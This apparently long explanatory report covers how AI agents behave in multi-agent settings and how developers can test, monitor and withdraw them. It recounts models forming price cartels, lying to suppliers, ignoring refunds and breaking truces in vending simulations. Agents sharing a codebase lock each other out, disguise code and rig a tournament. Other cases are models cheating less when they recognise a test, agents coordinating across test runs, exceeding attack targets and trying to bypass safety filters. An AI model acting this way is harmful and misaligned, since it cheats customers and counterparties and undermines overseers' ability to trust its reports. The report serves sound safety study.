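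In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. With so few runs, two equally collusive models would differ by at least this much about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more opportunities to collude. But each of its emails was also more than twice as likely as Opus 4.8's to be about coordination.

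Misconduct didn't bring Fable 5 success. It finished behind both competitors in the Arena and earned less than Opus 4.7 when it played alone.

Opus 5 did better financially and behaved worse. It proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its Arena games. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports two more counts from Andon Labs. Opus 5 broke 11 truces with competitors, while the GPT model in the test broke two and the Kimi model one. It also refunded customers only $8.54 across six games, while GPT-5.6 Sol refunded $655 and still won. During one game, Opus 5 decided to save money by ignoring refund requests because it saw no clear penalty.

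GPT-5.6 Sol wasn't a trustworthy partner either. *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026) describes a game in which every agent bought drinks for $1.50 a bottle. Sol persuaded the others not to sell below $2.15, then charged $2.14 itself. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. When Opus 5 cut its price to $2.14, Sol complained to the simulated management and demanded that it penalize Opus 5.

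A simple example explains Sol's move. Suppose three machines share 30 customers a day, and everyone buys from the cheapest machine. A seller that keeps to the agreement sells ten bottles at a profit of $0.65 each and earns $6.50. If it undercuts the others by a cent, it sells 30 bottles at a profit of $0.64 each and earns $19.20. If the others match its price the next day, each seller earns $6.40 a day from then on, only ten cents less than before.

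Cartels are fragile for the same reason. An agent that refuses to join can break a cartel on its own if it has enough stock to serve the customers it attracts, so the developer of a single agent can do a lot for buyers and others outside the deal.

### What honesty costs

Earlier models had both colluded and mistreated customers and suppliers, but later models did one without the other. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Opus 5.5 considered colluding about thirty times, decided against it each time and joined no cartel. It still refused to give customers refunds and lied to suppliers.

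In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda and asked the supplier for $1.00. When the supplier refused, Opus 5.5 falsely told a competing supplier that it was already paying $1.00, and the competitor matched that price. In another run, it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as what its previous distributor had charged for months. Because models often misremember prices, Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose.

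| Model | Average balance after a year alone | Lied to others | Fixed prices in the Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Yes | No |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Yes | No |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Yes | No |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | No | None reported |

GPT-6 Astra earned the most without lying, so an agent doesn't have to lie to do well in this market. The table can't show how much a particular model would lose by becoming honest, because the models also differ in how well they plan, remember and bargain. The lie did pay in the soda example, and the developer of an honest agent has to make up for missing such gains in other ways, for example by having the agent ask more suppliers for real quotes.

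Opus 5.5's record also shows that a developer has to test for each kind of misconduct separately. The model's refusal to fix prices would have been a poor predictor of how it treated suppliers.

### The instructions, the simulation or the training

The instruction to maximise money may be part of the cause, but it can't be the whole explanation, because models with the same instructions behaved very differently. GPT-5.5 refused every cartel, and Sonnet 4.5, an older Claude model, turned down collusion on the grounds that integrity mattered more than short-term gains. To find out whether the instruction contributes, a tester could run the same model for another year with the same goal and an added rule against lying and price-fixing.

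The lack of enforcement may also matter. In the Arena games with Opus 5, agents could email their management, but every message received the same automatic reply, that management "may or may not" act on it, and management never did. Opus 5 reasoned correctly that it could ignore refund requests without penalty.

Alternatively, the models may have misbehaved because they knew no real people were involved. Fable 5 considered skipping a refund "since customers are part of the simulation anyway". If so, the results are less worrying for agents that deal with real people, but the same awareness can also improve conduct. Andon Labs found that when Opus 4.8 declined to do something unethical, it seemed to do so out of fear of consequences. In one case, it turned down collusion as "risky and probably against the rules". An agent with that motive might collude in a real market if it expected to get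 away with it.

More recent models react more strongly to the possibility of a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment using one task with a planted shortcut. Adding one line that described the task as part of a benchmark for agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the findings tentative.

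On Vending-Bench, the same awareness appears to have made Fable 5.2 a worse trader. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), the model recalled details from a paper about the benchmark, and it took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and customer complaints for test questions. It bargained weakly, placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices, and came 12th.

It is hard to correct for evaluation awareness without knowing whether it makes a model's behaviour better or worse. In Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2, a related model, 43% of transcripts scored high enough to link the model's internal signs of recognising a test to a concrete choice it made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic did not report whether those choices were better or worse than they would otherwise have been, or by how much. For Opus 4.8,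 Anthropic did suppress the internal signals and found only modest changes in behaviour.

The evidence that training played a part comes from Anthropic, which can compare models trained in different ways, while Andon Labs sees only the finished models. Anthropic's finding also fits what Andon Labs saw, which was deception in Opus 4.7 but none in Opus 4.8. But the hardening can't be the only cause of misconduct, because Opus 4.8 didn't have it and still joined cartels. An agent that is good at pursuing profit may discover collusion without special training.

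### Collusion without agreement

Collusion is coordination among agents that benefits them at the expense of outsiders. It is easiest to detect when the agents discuss it. Anthropic tested what happens when they can't discuss it, using a *Bertrand game*, in which sellers of the same product compete only on price. In the textbook version, each seller undercuts the others until the price is close to cost. Anthropic put three to eight agents in such a market, where each paid the same wholesale price of 10 and tried to maximise its own profit.

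When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. In the first round, one wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public board of listings.

Identical prices alone don't prove collusion, because fully competitive sellers would also charge the same price, just above 10. A matching price harms buyers when it stays well above cost. A developer therefore can't detect the problem by searching its agent's messages for agreements, or prevent it by blocking the agent's email.

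An agent may refuse to collude and still help keep prices high. NeuronFeed's *claude fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing* describes Fable 5 telling a competitor that it would never agree to fix prices while privately planning to match competitors' prices. US competition law forbids agreements to fix prices but generally allows sellers to follow each other's prices independently, so this plan might have been legal.

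Economists have usually explained how sellers keep prices high without an agreement by pointing to an implied threat that anyone who undercuts will start a price war. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, prove that threats aren't necessary. In their model, one seller uses a learning method with *no regret*, which means that in the long run it earns at least as much as it would have by always charging the best single price. The other seller then chooses prices that earn it at least as much as random prices would. Prices end up far above the competitive level, although neither seller punishes the other.

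Suppose one customer a day buys from the cheaper of two sellers and will pay up to $20. Each item costs either seller $10, and both charge whole dollars. Seller B tosses a coin each day to choose between $15 and $20, whatever seller A does. Seller A learns from experience which price earns the most. At $14, it sells every day and earns $4 a day. At $19, it sells on half the days and earns $9 each time, an average of $4.50 a day, so it settles on $19. Customers then pay $15 on half the days and $19 on the others, an average of $17.

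B earns $2.50 a day on average. If B charged any fixed price above $12, A would learn to undercut it and B would earn nothing. If both charged $12 and split the sales, each would earn $1 a day, and at $11 each would earn $0.50. Both sellers are therefore much better off with the high prices, although all they have done is learn the best price for the market, in A's case, and toss a coin, in B's.

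*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes a test for collusion that relies on a seller's own data. For each price the seller charged, an auditor checks whether a different price would have earned more under the same conditions. A seller that regularly passes up such gains fails the test. If both sellers in the example charge $19 and split the sales, each earns $4.50 a day. Either could have charged $18, made every sale and earned $8. A seller that passes up the extra $3.50 every day is probably counting on its competitor to do the same.

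In the example with the coin-tossing seller, B fails the audit because a price of $18 would have earned it more every day. A passes because no other price would have done better against B's coin tosses, even though A's customers pay far more than they would in a competitive market. A developer whose own agent passes the audit has therefore shown that the agent isn't passing up earnings, but not that the market is competitive.

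The auditor also has to know how many sales other prices would have brought, so the agent may occasionally need to try a range of prices. A 2025 follow-up by Hartline, Wang and Zhang shows that a seller can pass the audit by exaggerating its costs. If a seller that charges $19 says its cost is $17.50, it appears to earn $0.75 a day by making half the sales at $19, but only $0.50 by making all of them at $18. A developer that audits its own agent knows the true cost, so it can avoid this error if it wants to.

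### Three agents and one codebase

Agents can also harm each other when no money is at stake. In a test based on behaviour it had seen in real use, Anthropic told three copies of one model to translate the same Python program, which was running on a shared computer, each into a different language. None of the copies knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic watched each run for up to four hours and repeated the experiment 120 times with each model.

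All the models quickly assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly searched for the others' programs and shut them down. Some disguised their code as another agent's. One Opus 4.6 agent planned to have its Rust program identify itself as TypeScript so that the TypeScript agent's script would not shut it down.

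Anthropic sorted the endings into four groups. In a settlement by force, one agent locked the others out. In a settlement by passivity, all but one agent gave up. In a truce, all the agents agreed on a resolution. The remaining conflicts were unsettled when time ran out.

With Mythos 5, 98% of the runs (about 118 of 120) ended in a truce. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or remained unsettled. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models ended within two hours.

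The figure for Mythos 5 covers only how the conflicts ended. In some runs with Mythos 5 and its predecessor Mythos Preview, one agent locked the others out, then restored their access and made peace. On a real system, those lockouts could have stopped other people's work before access was restored. Anthropic concludes that more capable models aren't necessarily better at coordinating and can use force more quickly.

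Opus 4.8 was among the models that attacked the others, even though Anthropic had removed the training in robustness against adversarial agents. Leaving out such training therefore doesn't stop an agent from attacking others. One Opus 4.8 agent hid its attack script under a harmless-looking name. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 behaved worst, which Anthropic attributes to their repeated failure to consider what the other agents were trying to do.

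A developer can reduce the damage from such misjudgements by having its agent look for an innocent explanation before it retaliates. Suppose that locking out a real attacker without waiting for a person to check saves $1,000, while locking out a colleague by mistake costs $4,000. An immediate lockout is then worthwhile only if the agent is more than 80% sure that it faces an attacker. While it waits for that check, the agent can back up its own work, which harms nobody if the other agent is innocent.

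### Truces the users didn't choose

In many of the runs that ended well, the agents apologised in notes to each other, removed their malicious code, explained the conflict and asked for a human to step in. This is about the best they could do, because only the people who gave the conflicting orders could decide which language they wanted.

Some Mythos 5 agents decided among themselves who would control the codebase by holding a tournament to see which language produced the fastest program. The agents for Go and TypeScript then gave up the codebase to the Rust agent. The Rust agent had looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping".

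The tournament ended the fighting, but two agents abandoned their users' instructions because of a contest that no user had approved. The users may have had reasons for their choice that a speed test doesn't measure, such as which language their staff can maintain. The contest also rewarded the agent that was best at choosing the criteria.

Continued conflict would have served none of the users, but a ceasefire would have ended it just as well as the tournament did. A developer can let its agent agree to stop, restore damaged files and share information with the other agents, while leaving the choice of language to the users. If the users can't be reached, the agent can leave the original Python program running.

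A truce can also harm people outside it. When the vending agents agreed to end a price war, their customers paid more. An instruction to cooperate or avoid conflict would therefore need an exception for competitors. Andon Labs counted Opus 5's broken truces as misconduct. But breaking a promise to keep prices high can benefit buyers, though a better-designed agent wouldn't have made the promise.

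### Limiting the means as well as the goal

The instructions in Vending-Bench specify what the agent should maximise but give little guidance on how. A developer can add limits on the agent's methods. TechRepublic recommends forbidding it to make false claims to counterparties, coordinate prices with competitors, retaliate against complaints or refuse valid refunds.

Some evidence suggests that instructions against cheating and coercion help. In one of Anthropic's tests, an agent was given a computer task that was impossible as written, such as labelling an entry that didn't exist. It could report the problem or create a fake entry and label that. Opus 4.8 cheated less often than earlier Claude models, and instructions that discouraged cheating reduced the rate further. TechRepublic also cites the Manager Coercion Benchmark, in which a clear instruction not to coerce others reduced the worst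 escalation in every model tested. Neither test involved a competitive market, so the effect there could be smaller.

Instructions may not be enough, because a model that can find reasons to break its own rule may also find reasons to break its developer's. In one run, Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation". Later in the same run, it considered proposing a pricing agreement anyway, reasoning that the agreement could pass as "market stabilization".

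The developer can instead put some limits in the software around the model. If the software caps total payments at $500 for any supplier that hasn't yet delivered, a fraudulent membership offer can't cost $9,000, however convincing it is. This gives an agent some of the protection that Opus 4.7 may have gained from its training, without teaching it to mistrust or mislead anyone. But a low cap also prevents large first orders, which rules out the wholesale discounts that Fable 5.2 missed. The developer could raise the cap after each successful delivery.

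### Checking what the agent tells others

An honest agent can still bargain hard. Andon Labs points out that asking for a low price is normal negotiation, while citing a made-up price history is lying. The agent can also keep its budget secret, ask for a bulk discount, or say truthfully that it is talking to other suppliers.

A developer can enforce part of this distinction with an automatic check. Before an email goes out, software could compare any price the agent attributes to another supplier with the quotes and invoices on file. This check would have stopped the email in which Opus 5.5 claimed to pay $1.00 for sodas that cost it $1.35. A vaguer lie, such as a mention of better offers elsewhere, would be harder to catch. A second model could look for such lies, but it would also make mistakes.

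Honesty towards counterparties also protects the principal in the long run. A supplier that discovers one invented quote has reason to doubt everything else the agent tells it, and may charge every agent from the same developer higher prices. The simulation may not capture this harm, because it covers only a year and many of the lies went to new suppliers. A company that uses its agents for years would suffer more of it.

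### Giving the agent someone to ask

Telling an agent to ask a person works only if someone answers. Vending-Bench tells its agents to expect no help, and the Arena's management channel never led to any action. A developer should decide in advance who receives the agent's questions, how quickly they have to respond, and what the agent does in the meantime. For example, an agent in a conflict over shared files can stop changing them, and a vending agent can leave its prices unchanged while it waits for advice on a competitor's proposal.

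The person also needs evidence beyond the agent's own account. GPT-5.6 Sol demanded a penalty for a competitor that had only matched Sol's own breach of their agreement. Anyone who read only that complaint might have punished the wrong party. If the channel also delivers the relevant emails and price records, the person can check who did what.

The developer can keep people from approving requests unread by having the agent ask only about actions that would be hard to undo or would affect outsiders, such as revoking another agent's access or accepting a competitor's pricing proposal. The agent could still haggle over a case of crisps without asking. TechRepublic similarly recommends human review of price changes, refund denials and claims made in negotiations above a set level of value or risk.

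### Rewards that don't pay for lies

If a developer rewards an agent in training only for the money it ends up with, saving money by lying is rewarded as much as saving the same amount by finding a better supplier. Suppose an agent buying 1,000 sodas gets the price lowered from $1.35 to $1.00 by inventing a quote, which raises its reward by $350. If a grader detects half of such lies, the penalty for each detected lie has to exceed $700 to make lying unprofitable on average.

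The grader can do what Andon Labs did and compare the agent's claims with figures the agent has already seen. For training, the developer would also need scenarios with both fraudulent and honest suppliers. The agent would earn a reward for refusing the fraud and for getting a good price from the honest supplier by fair means, and lose it for lying to either. This would separate the defensive skill from the dishonesty, as Anthropic was trying to do after Opus 4.8.

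An agent can also learn from penalties to hide its misconduct. Fable 5 lied and colluded but refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to make it. Andon Labs speculates that the model avoids what is easy to detect rather than what does the most harm. If that is right, training with a grader that catches only explicit price-fixing could produce an agent that raises prices by quietly matching its competitors. A developer can check for this by also grading results that careful wording can't disguise, such as what customers paid, what the goods cost and how many valid refund requests went unanswered.

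## Testing against agents you cannot obtain

Before release, a developer needs to know how its agent will behave with other companies' agents. But the developer usually can't copy those agents into its own test system, and some of them don't exist yet, so it has to test with stand-ins and then judge how far to trust the results.

### A procedure

Suppose a company is about to release an agent that books restaurant tables for diners. The agent will deal with restaurants' agents and compete for tables with other diners' agents. The company could test it in six steps:

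1. List the kinds of agent it expects to meet. These might include honest restaurant agents that use unfamiliar formats, restaurant agents that overbook, fraudsters that collect deposits for restaurants that don't exist, rival booking agents, and copies of its own agent. The list should also cover ordinary faults, such as late replies, malformed messages and contradictory results, which Reid and colleagues recommend introducing on purpose.
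2. Build or borrow several samples of each kind. The company can give different language models different instructions, write simple programs that always behave in one way, or pay to use commercial agents.
3. Keep some samples out of training, including at least one whole kind. If the agent has practised against every sort of fraud on the list, the test can't show how it copes with a new one.
4. Vary the number of each kind. An agent that shares tables fairly with its own copies may get nothing as the only polite agent in a crowd.
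5. Measure harm to the principal, to counterparties and to outsiders separately. Suppose the agent reserves three tables for each diner and cancels two of them an hour before dinner. Its principals always get a table, but restaurants lose business and people who phone find everything full. A score for successful bookings would hide both harms.
6. Decide which results would allow release, and which later events would end it. The company should write these conditions down before it sees any results, because it will be tempted to excuse a bad result once it has announced a launch date.

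### Held-out co-players

The standard method for testing with unfamiliar agents comes from research on small simulated worlds. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced more than 80 test scenarios. Each placed the agents under test in a game with a *background population* of agents they had never met. The tested agents could practise the game beforehand, but only with each other.

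Leibo and colleagues give the example of a company that makes self-driving cars. The company doesn't know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or the majority, and the share could change overnight if a competitor recalled its cars. Melting Pot therefore tests both cases. Most of the agents are the developer's own in resident mode, and most are unfamiliar agents in visitor mode. The Concordia contest later adopted both modes.

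The two modes usually test different skills, so an agent could easily pass one test and fail the other. Suppose the company's booking agents take turns when a table becomes free. In resident mode, eight of them might meet two agents that grab every table, and the eight have to keep taking turns among themselves without letting the newcomers take everything. In visitor mode, one of them might join nine agents that give each table to whoever has waited longest, and it has to work out this rule and follow it.

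In a third mode, *universalisation*, copies of a single agent fill every place. One training method did well in a simulated chemistry task, but not when Leibo and colleagues ran it in this mode, because some of its agents had specialised in one part of the work and relied on others to do the rest.

Leibo and colleagues gave background agents particular habits by rewarding them for specific events in the game, then combined simple habits with short rules. One agent cleaned a shared river only while others were cleaning it too. The researchers watched each candidate for 10 to 30 games and rejected those that didn't behave as intended. A developer should check its stand-ins the same way, because a simulated fraudster that never asks for money makes any agent look safe.

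They also trained a separate agent directly on each test scenario and used its score as a rough upper limit. Without this comparison, a developer can't tell whether a low score is due to a poor agent or to partners that no agent could do well with.

Which agents look better can depend on whose rewards a test measures. Leibo and colleagues trained some agents to maximise the whole group's reward. In two coordination games, some of these prosocial agents did about as well in training as selfish ones, but scored closer to random play in the tests. They had learned only to cooperate, so defectors exploited them. Yet across the games, the unfamiliar agents in the tests earned more on average when they played with prosocial agents. A developer that measured only its own agents' rewards would tend to choose the selfish versions, and would not see that other agents earned less on average with them.

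Averages can hide harm to counterparties too. In a game based on Chicken, where the worst outcome is that neither side gives way, prosocial agents greatly increased the strangers' average reward but made their rewards slightly more unequal, because not every stranger found a prosocial partner.

*Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) extended the method to games where players have different roles, which the agents also don't know during training. Concordia, its successor for language models, added a final round in which the best agents played each other. Each agent therefore faced unfamiliar agents whose behaviour the organisers hadn't designed, though they all ran on the same small model.

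Before any team took part, Smith and colleagues labelled each Concordia scenario with the skills it should require, so they couldn't fit the labels to the results. Agents averaged less than half of the maximum score in most scenarios, but close to 90% of it in one. A developer should therefore set a minimum score for each scenario, because a good average could hide a disastrous result with one kind of partner.

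Simulated businesses such as Vending-Bench Arena and Magentic Marketplace let a developer pair its agent with other companies' models. They don't include the agents, with their own instructions, tools and limits, that other companies have built on those models.

### What 300 clean runs show

Suppose the booking agent causes no serious failure in 300 independent runs. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. That chance is about 5% when the failure rate is 1%, and lower when the rate is higher. Statisticians therefore call 1% the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. Dividing 3 by the number of clean runs approximates this bound.

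This bound applies only if the agent meets the same kinds of counterparty in use, in the same proportions. Suppose 5% of real counterparties are of a kind the company didn't test, and the agent fails with them 40% of the time. Its overall failure rate could then be

0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 40% = 0.95% + 2% = 2.95%,

which is almost three times the bound. If the company ran 3,000 clean tests with the same stand-ins, the figure would fall only to about 2.1%. But ten runs with the missing kind would reveal the problem with a probability of 1 − 0.6¹⁰, or 99.4%. After the first few hundred runs, new kinds of counterparty are therefore worth far more than repetition.

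The company can't test its agent against a kind of agent it hasn't thought of, but it can estimate how badly an unfamiliar kind would affect it. It could train one version without any fraudsters, another without any restaurants that overbook, and so on, then test each version against the kind left out of its training. If the failure rate jumps every time, the company should expect a similar jump from kinds missing from its list.

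The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent. Suppose the 300 runs used ten stand-ins, 30 times each, and whether the agent fails depends only on which stand-in it meets. The company then has ten independent observations, and the upper bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or 26%. If all ten stand-ins are copies of one model with slightly different instructions, they may provide fewer than ten independent observations.

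Test runs can also influence each other directly. According to Anderson, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that instances of Claude Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other test runs. To keep runs independent, a developer has to start each one from a clean state and block any channel between them.

Correlation causes a different problem once the agent is in use. Suppose 1,000 copies of the booking agent each fail on 1% of days. If they fail independently, about ten will fail on a typical day. If they all react to the same trigger, such as a change to a popular booking site, they might all work for 99 days and all fail on the hundredth. The average failure rate is the same, but a company with only enough staff to handle ten failed bookings a day can't handle a thousand at once.

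Adaptive opponents weaken the bound further, because they look for the cases that random testing misses. Suppose a certain wording makes the agent pay a false deposit, and the stand-ins use it once in 1,000 runs. The agent has a 74% chance of completing 300 runs without encountering it. A real fraudster who discovers the wording will use it every time and may share it with others. If fraudsters make up 2% of encounters, the failure rate rises from 0.1% to 2%.

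To prepare for opponents it cannot obtain, a developer should have testers search its agent for weaknesses and record how much effort it took to find one. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 in a similar way, using attackers that adapted their prompt injections to the model as it wrote code, operated a computer and browsed the web.

Finally, the test has to detect failures. If the company's grading software misses half of them, 300 apparently clean runs support an upper bound on the failure rate no tighter than 2%. Failures can be easy to dismiss even when the software catches them. When peralice reviewed runs in which a grader had accused Fable 5.2 of cheating, the model's explanations at first made the grader look wrong. But the numbers in the model's descriptions of its solutions turned out to differ slightly from those in its code. A grader should therefore use payments and other records to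 check what an agent did, instead of relying on the agent's description.

### The joint evaluation gap

Even carefully chosen stand-ins can't reproduce how a particular group of real agents will interact. Reid and colleagues use the term *joint evaluation gap* for cases where no participant can test a shared system as a whole. Each company can test its own agent, but it can't see inside the others or run them in its own test environment.

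Where participants accept common rules, Reid and colleagues recommend requiring them all to take part in joint tests. These would run in a shared environment that resembles real use, records what happens and gives every participant the results. The tests would have to run for long periods, because tacit collusion and the exhaustion of shared resources can take many rounds to develop. They cite several projects building such environments, including work by ARIA, a British research funding agency.

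If no shared environment exists, or the company can't know in advance which agents will join, it can simulate plausible counterparties. Reid and colleagues suggest using other instances of the company's own agent as one option, but they warn that simulation is less realistic and depends on guesses about how other companies build their agents. Tests against copies are especially likely to make the agent look better than it is. Two copies will probably read "a table for eight" the same way, while another company's agent may think "eight" is the time. Cross-play, which pairs separately trained agents, exposes some of these misunderstandings.

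Joint testing has its own weaknesses. A company may not want rivals to study how its agent bargains, so a neutral operator might have to run the tests and keep the transcripts private. A participant could also submit an agent that behaves well only during the test. Reid and colleagues point out that a test can show that an agent has an ability, but can't show that it lacks one its owner has reason to hide.

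A developer should therefore treat another company's good behaviour in a joint test as evidence that the two agents can work together, but still limit what its own agent could lose if that behaviour changed. In open environments, where the developer can't predict how counterparties tend to behave, Reid and colleagues recommend testing against a capable, hostile opponent.

### What system cards leave out

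A company that builds on someone else's model may find that the provider has published few tests of this kind. Providers publish their test results in documents called system cards. In August 2026, Anderson found that Vending-Bench Arena was the only evaluation with several agents in any system card, apart from some basic capability tests in the card for Claude Opus 5.

Anthropic's Opus 5 card reports results for team versions of BrowseComp, a web research benchmark, and of a programming benchmark. They appear in the capabilities chapter with other results on coordinating several agents. These results help a customer decide whether to use a team of agents for a task, but they don't show how the model treats strangers with other goals or how the team affects people outside it.

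More recent cards may go further. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews Anthropic's November system card and discusses one part of its alignment chapter under the heading "The Anti-Swarm". This suggests that Anthropic has begun to treat group behaviour as a question of safety as well as capability.

After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the target it has permission to attack. Without OpenAI's product safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases, while GPT-6 Astra never did. This is a large improvement in one of the behaviors that caused the incident. But many of the agents involved had also taken orders from other agents, and a model that stays within its limits when working alone may still exceed them under pressure from a group.

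A rate of 0% also means little without the number of runs. Fifty clean runs are compatible with a true rate of almost 6%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. It advises interpreting the results in light of the model's awareness of being tested and the limits of the monitoring.

### When the agent recognises the test

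Test awareness is becoming more common. As cheema notes, it affected the model's choices in 32% of transcripts in Anthropic's audit of Opus 5 in July, and in 43% for Mythos 5.2 in November. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that this awareness may be more widespread than the company believes.

A test can be far less likely to catch a problem when the agent knows it is being tested. Fable 5.2 cheated 7% of the time when told it was in a benchmark. At that rate, a developer that ran 20 tests would see no cheating about 23% of the time. At the model's usual rate of 34%, only about one in 4,000 such sets of 20 tests would show no cheating.

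peralice also found that Fable 5.2 cheated in almost none of the environments in a set of deliberate traps, but did exploit a flaw in an ordinary programming benchmark. The traps may have been easier to recognise. This was one quick comparison, so it can't show how common the problem is.

Tests with several agents offer more clues that they are tests, because any of the stand-ins can behave unrealistically. A simulated restaurant might reply within a second at three in the morning, or a simulated rival might use the same phrases in every run. A developer can make its stand-ins more realistic by basing them on recorded conversations with real counterparties.

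The developer can also run the same encounter with and without announcing that it is a test. An agent is *evaluation-invariant* if it behaves the same whether or not it believes it is being tested. If the announcement changes the agent's behaviour, the agent is not evaluation-invariant. If the behaviour stays the same, the developer has learned less, because the agent may have recognised the test both times.

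### Watching the agent after release

A small release then tests the agent with real counterparties. If the booking company allows for a failure rate of 3% and caps the loss from each booking at $40, failures should cost it at most $1.20 per booking on average. It might start with 200 bookings on those terms.

The company has to keep watching because its earlier tests will go out of date. Reid and colleagues describe a booking agent that passes its tests in a marketplace with a few similar agents. Six months later, dozens of agents compete for scarce slots, expect faster replies and have adapted their strategies. The agent's own release may have contributed to these changes.

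The booking company can see some of the important signals by itself, but others depend on information from outside:

| Visible from the company's own side | Needs information from others |
|---|---|
| Bookings, payments and cancellations by its agent | Empty tables and lost income at restaurants |
| Attempts to exceed a spending cap or use a blocked tool | Whether the same fraud has reached other companies' agents |
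| Unfamiliar formats, slower replies and more refusals | The share of a city's tables that all booking agents hold at once |
| Scores on a fixed set of tests, repeated every week | Whether diners without an agent can still get a table |

The weekly tests help the company find the source of a problem. If scores on the fixed tests fall, the company's own agent has changed, perhaps because the provider updated the model. If those scores hold steady while live results get worse, the counterparties or the market have probably changed.

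No single company can obtain everything in the right-hand column. Reid and colleagues call this the *population-scale monitoring gap*. On a shared platform, the rules can require participants to report incidents, and the operator can combine their data. In an open environment, nobody can do this. The booking company could at least phone a sample of restaurants and ask what its agent has cost them.

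A company can also miss warning signs from its own agents. According to Anderson, when OpenAI cleared the message board its test agents had set up, it didn't realize what the board was, and the agents later rebuilt it. He recommends monitoring an agent with a different model, ideally from a different family, because whatever makes the agent misbehave could also affect a similar monitor.

To measure how many failures its reviewers miss, a company can plant known failures among the cases they check, as Reid and colleagues suggest. If the reviewers catch 16 of 20 planted failures and also find eight real ones, there are probably about ten real failures in total, assuming the planted ones are about as hard to spot.

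The company also has to consider whether a reported rate is per completion or per task. Anthropic found that Opus 5 tried to bypass safety filters or network restrictions, or to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored internally. A completion is a single response from the model, and a long task can require thousands. If the rate were 0.01% and each completion were independent, a task with 5,000 completions would have a 39% chance of including at least one such attempt.

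Anthropic's *Risk Report* distinguishes monitoring that reviews actions afterwards from controls that block them. Reviewing the booking agent's messages every evening is enough to catch rudeness to restaurants, but a large deposit needs a control that can block the payment before it is sent.

### When to withdraw

The conditions for withdrawing the agent should depend on how serious and frequent the failures are. The company should stop the agent at once after a single irreversible harm, such as sending a diner's medical details to a stranger. For minor failures, the company needs a threshold that chance alone will rarely cross.

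Suppose the booking company hopes that its agent fails 1% of the time but fears that the true rate is 3%. It could pause the agent if at least six of the first 200 bookings fail. If the true rate is 1%, the company would pause the agent less than 2% of the time, and if it is 3%, a little more than half the time. A second check after 400 bookings, with a threshold of nine failures, would catch a 3% rate about 85% of the time. But at that rate about 12 bookings would have failed by then, so a company whose failures are expensive should set lower thresholds and accept more false alarms.

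News from elsewhere can also be a reason to reconsider. In September 2026, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" because recent disclosures about incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. The booking company could likewise repeat its tests whenever another company reports a new kind of fraud, the model's provider releases an update, or a large new platform sends its agents into the market.

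The company can withdraw the agent partially by lowering its spending cap, requiring human approval, or restricting it to restaurants it already knows. Some limits should take effect automatically. Reid and colleagues recommend *circuit breakers*, which are hard limits on how fast an agent can act, how much it can spend and how often it can use a tool.

If the company has to shut the agent down, it needs to stop everything the agent has started. Subagents can keep running after the agent that launched them has stopped, so Reid and colleagues recommend passing the shutdown signal on to them and giving each a time limit in case the signal fails. The company also needs a list of open commitments and someone to deal with them. Otherwise, if it stops the agent at six on a Saturday evening, restaurants will keep holding the spare tables the agent was about to cancel.

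## Deploying in a marketplace of buying and selling agents

In a marketplace, a buyer's agent has to find suitable sellers, decide when to stop looking, and agree on terms. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) studied all these steps in a simulated market with 100 customer agents and 300 business agents. The businesses are Mexican restaurants in one version and contractors in the other.

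Each restaurant customer wants one to three dishes and one or two amenities, such as outdoor seating or live music. The customer's agent searches a directory that lists only names and descriptions, then messages restaurants to ask about prices and amenities. A restaurant's agent can answer questions and send a formal offer. The customer's agent completes the purchase by paying for one of the offers.

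The customer gets value from a purchase only if it includes every dish and amenity they want. Their gain is then the value of the order, which Bansal and colleagues set at twice its average price, minus what the agent paid. If anything is missing, the customer loses the amount paid. For example, a dish that costs $11 on average is worth $22 to the customer. They gain $12 if the agent buys it for $10 at a restaurant with the right amenities, but lose $9 if the agent buys it for $9 at a restaurant without them.

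The sum over all purchases is the market's *consumer welfare*. It excludes what the restaurants earn, so if an agent bargains a price down by $1, consumer welfare rises by $1 even though the restaurant loses that $1.

### Search and the number of options

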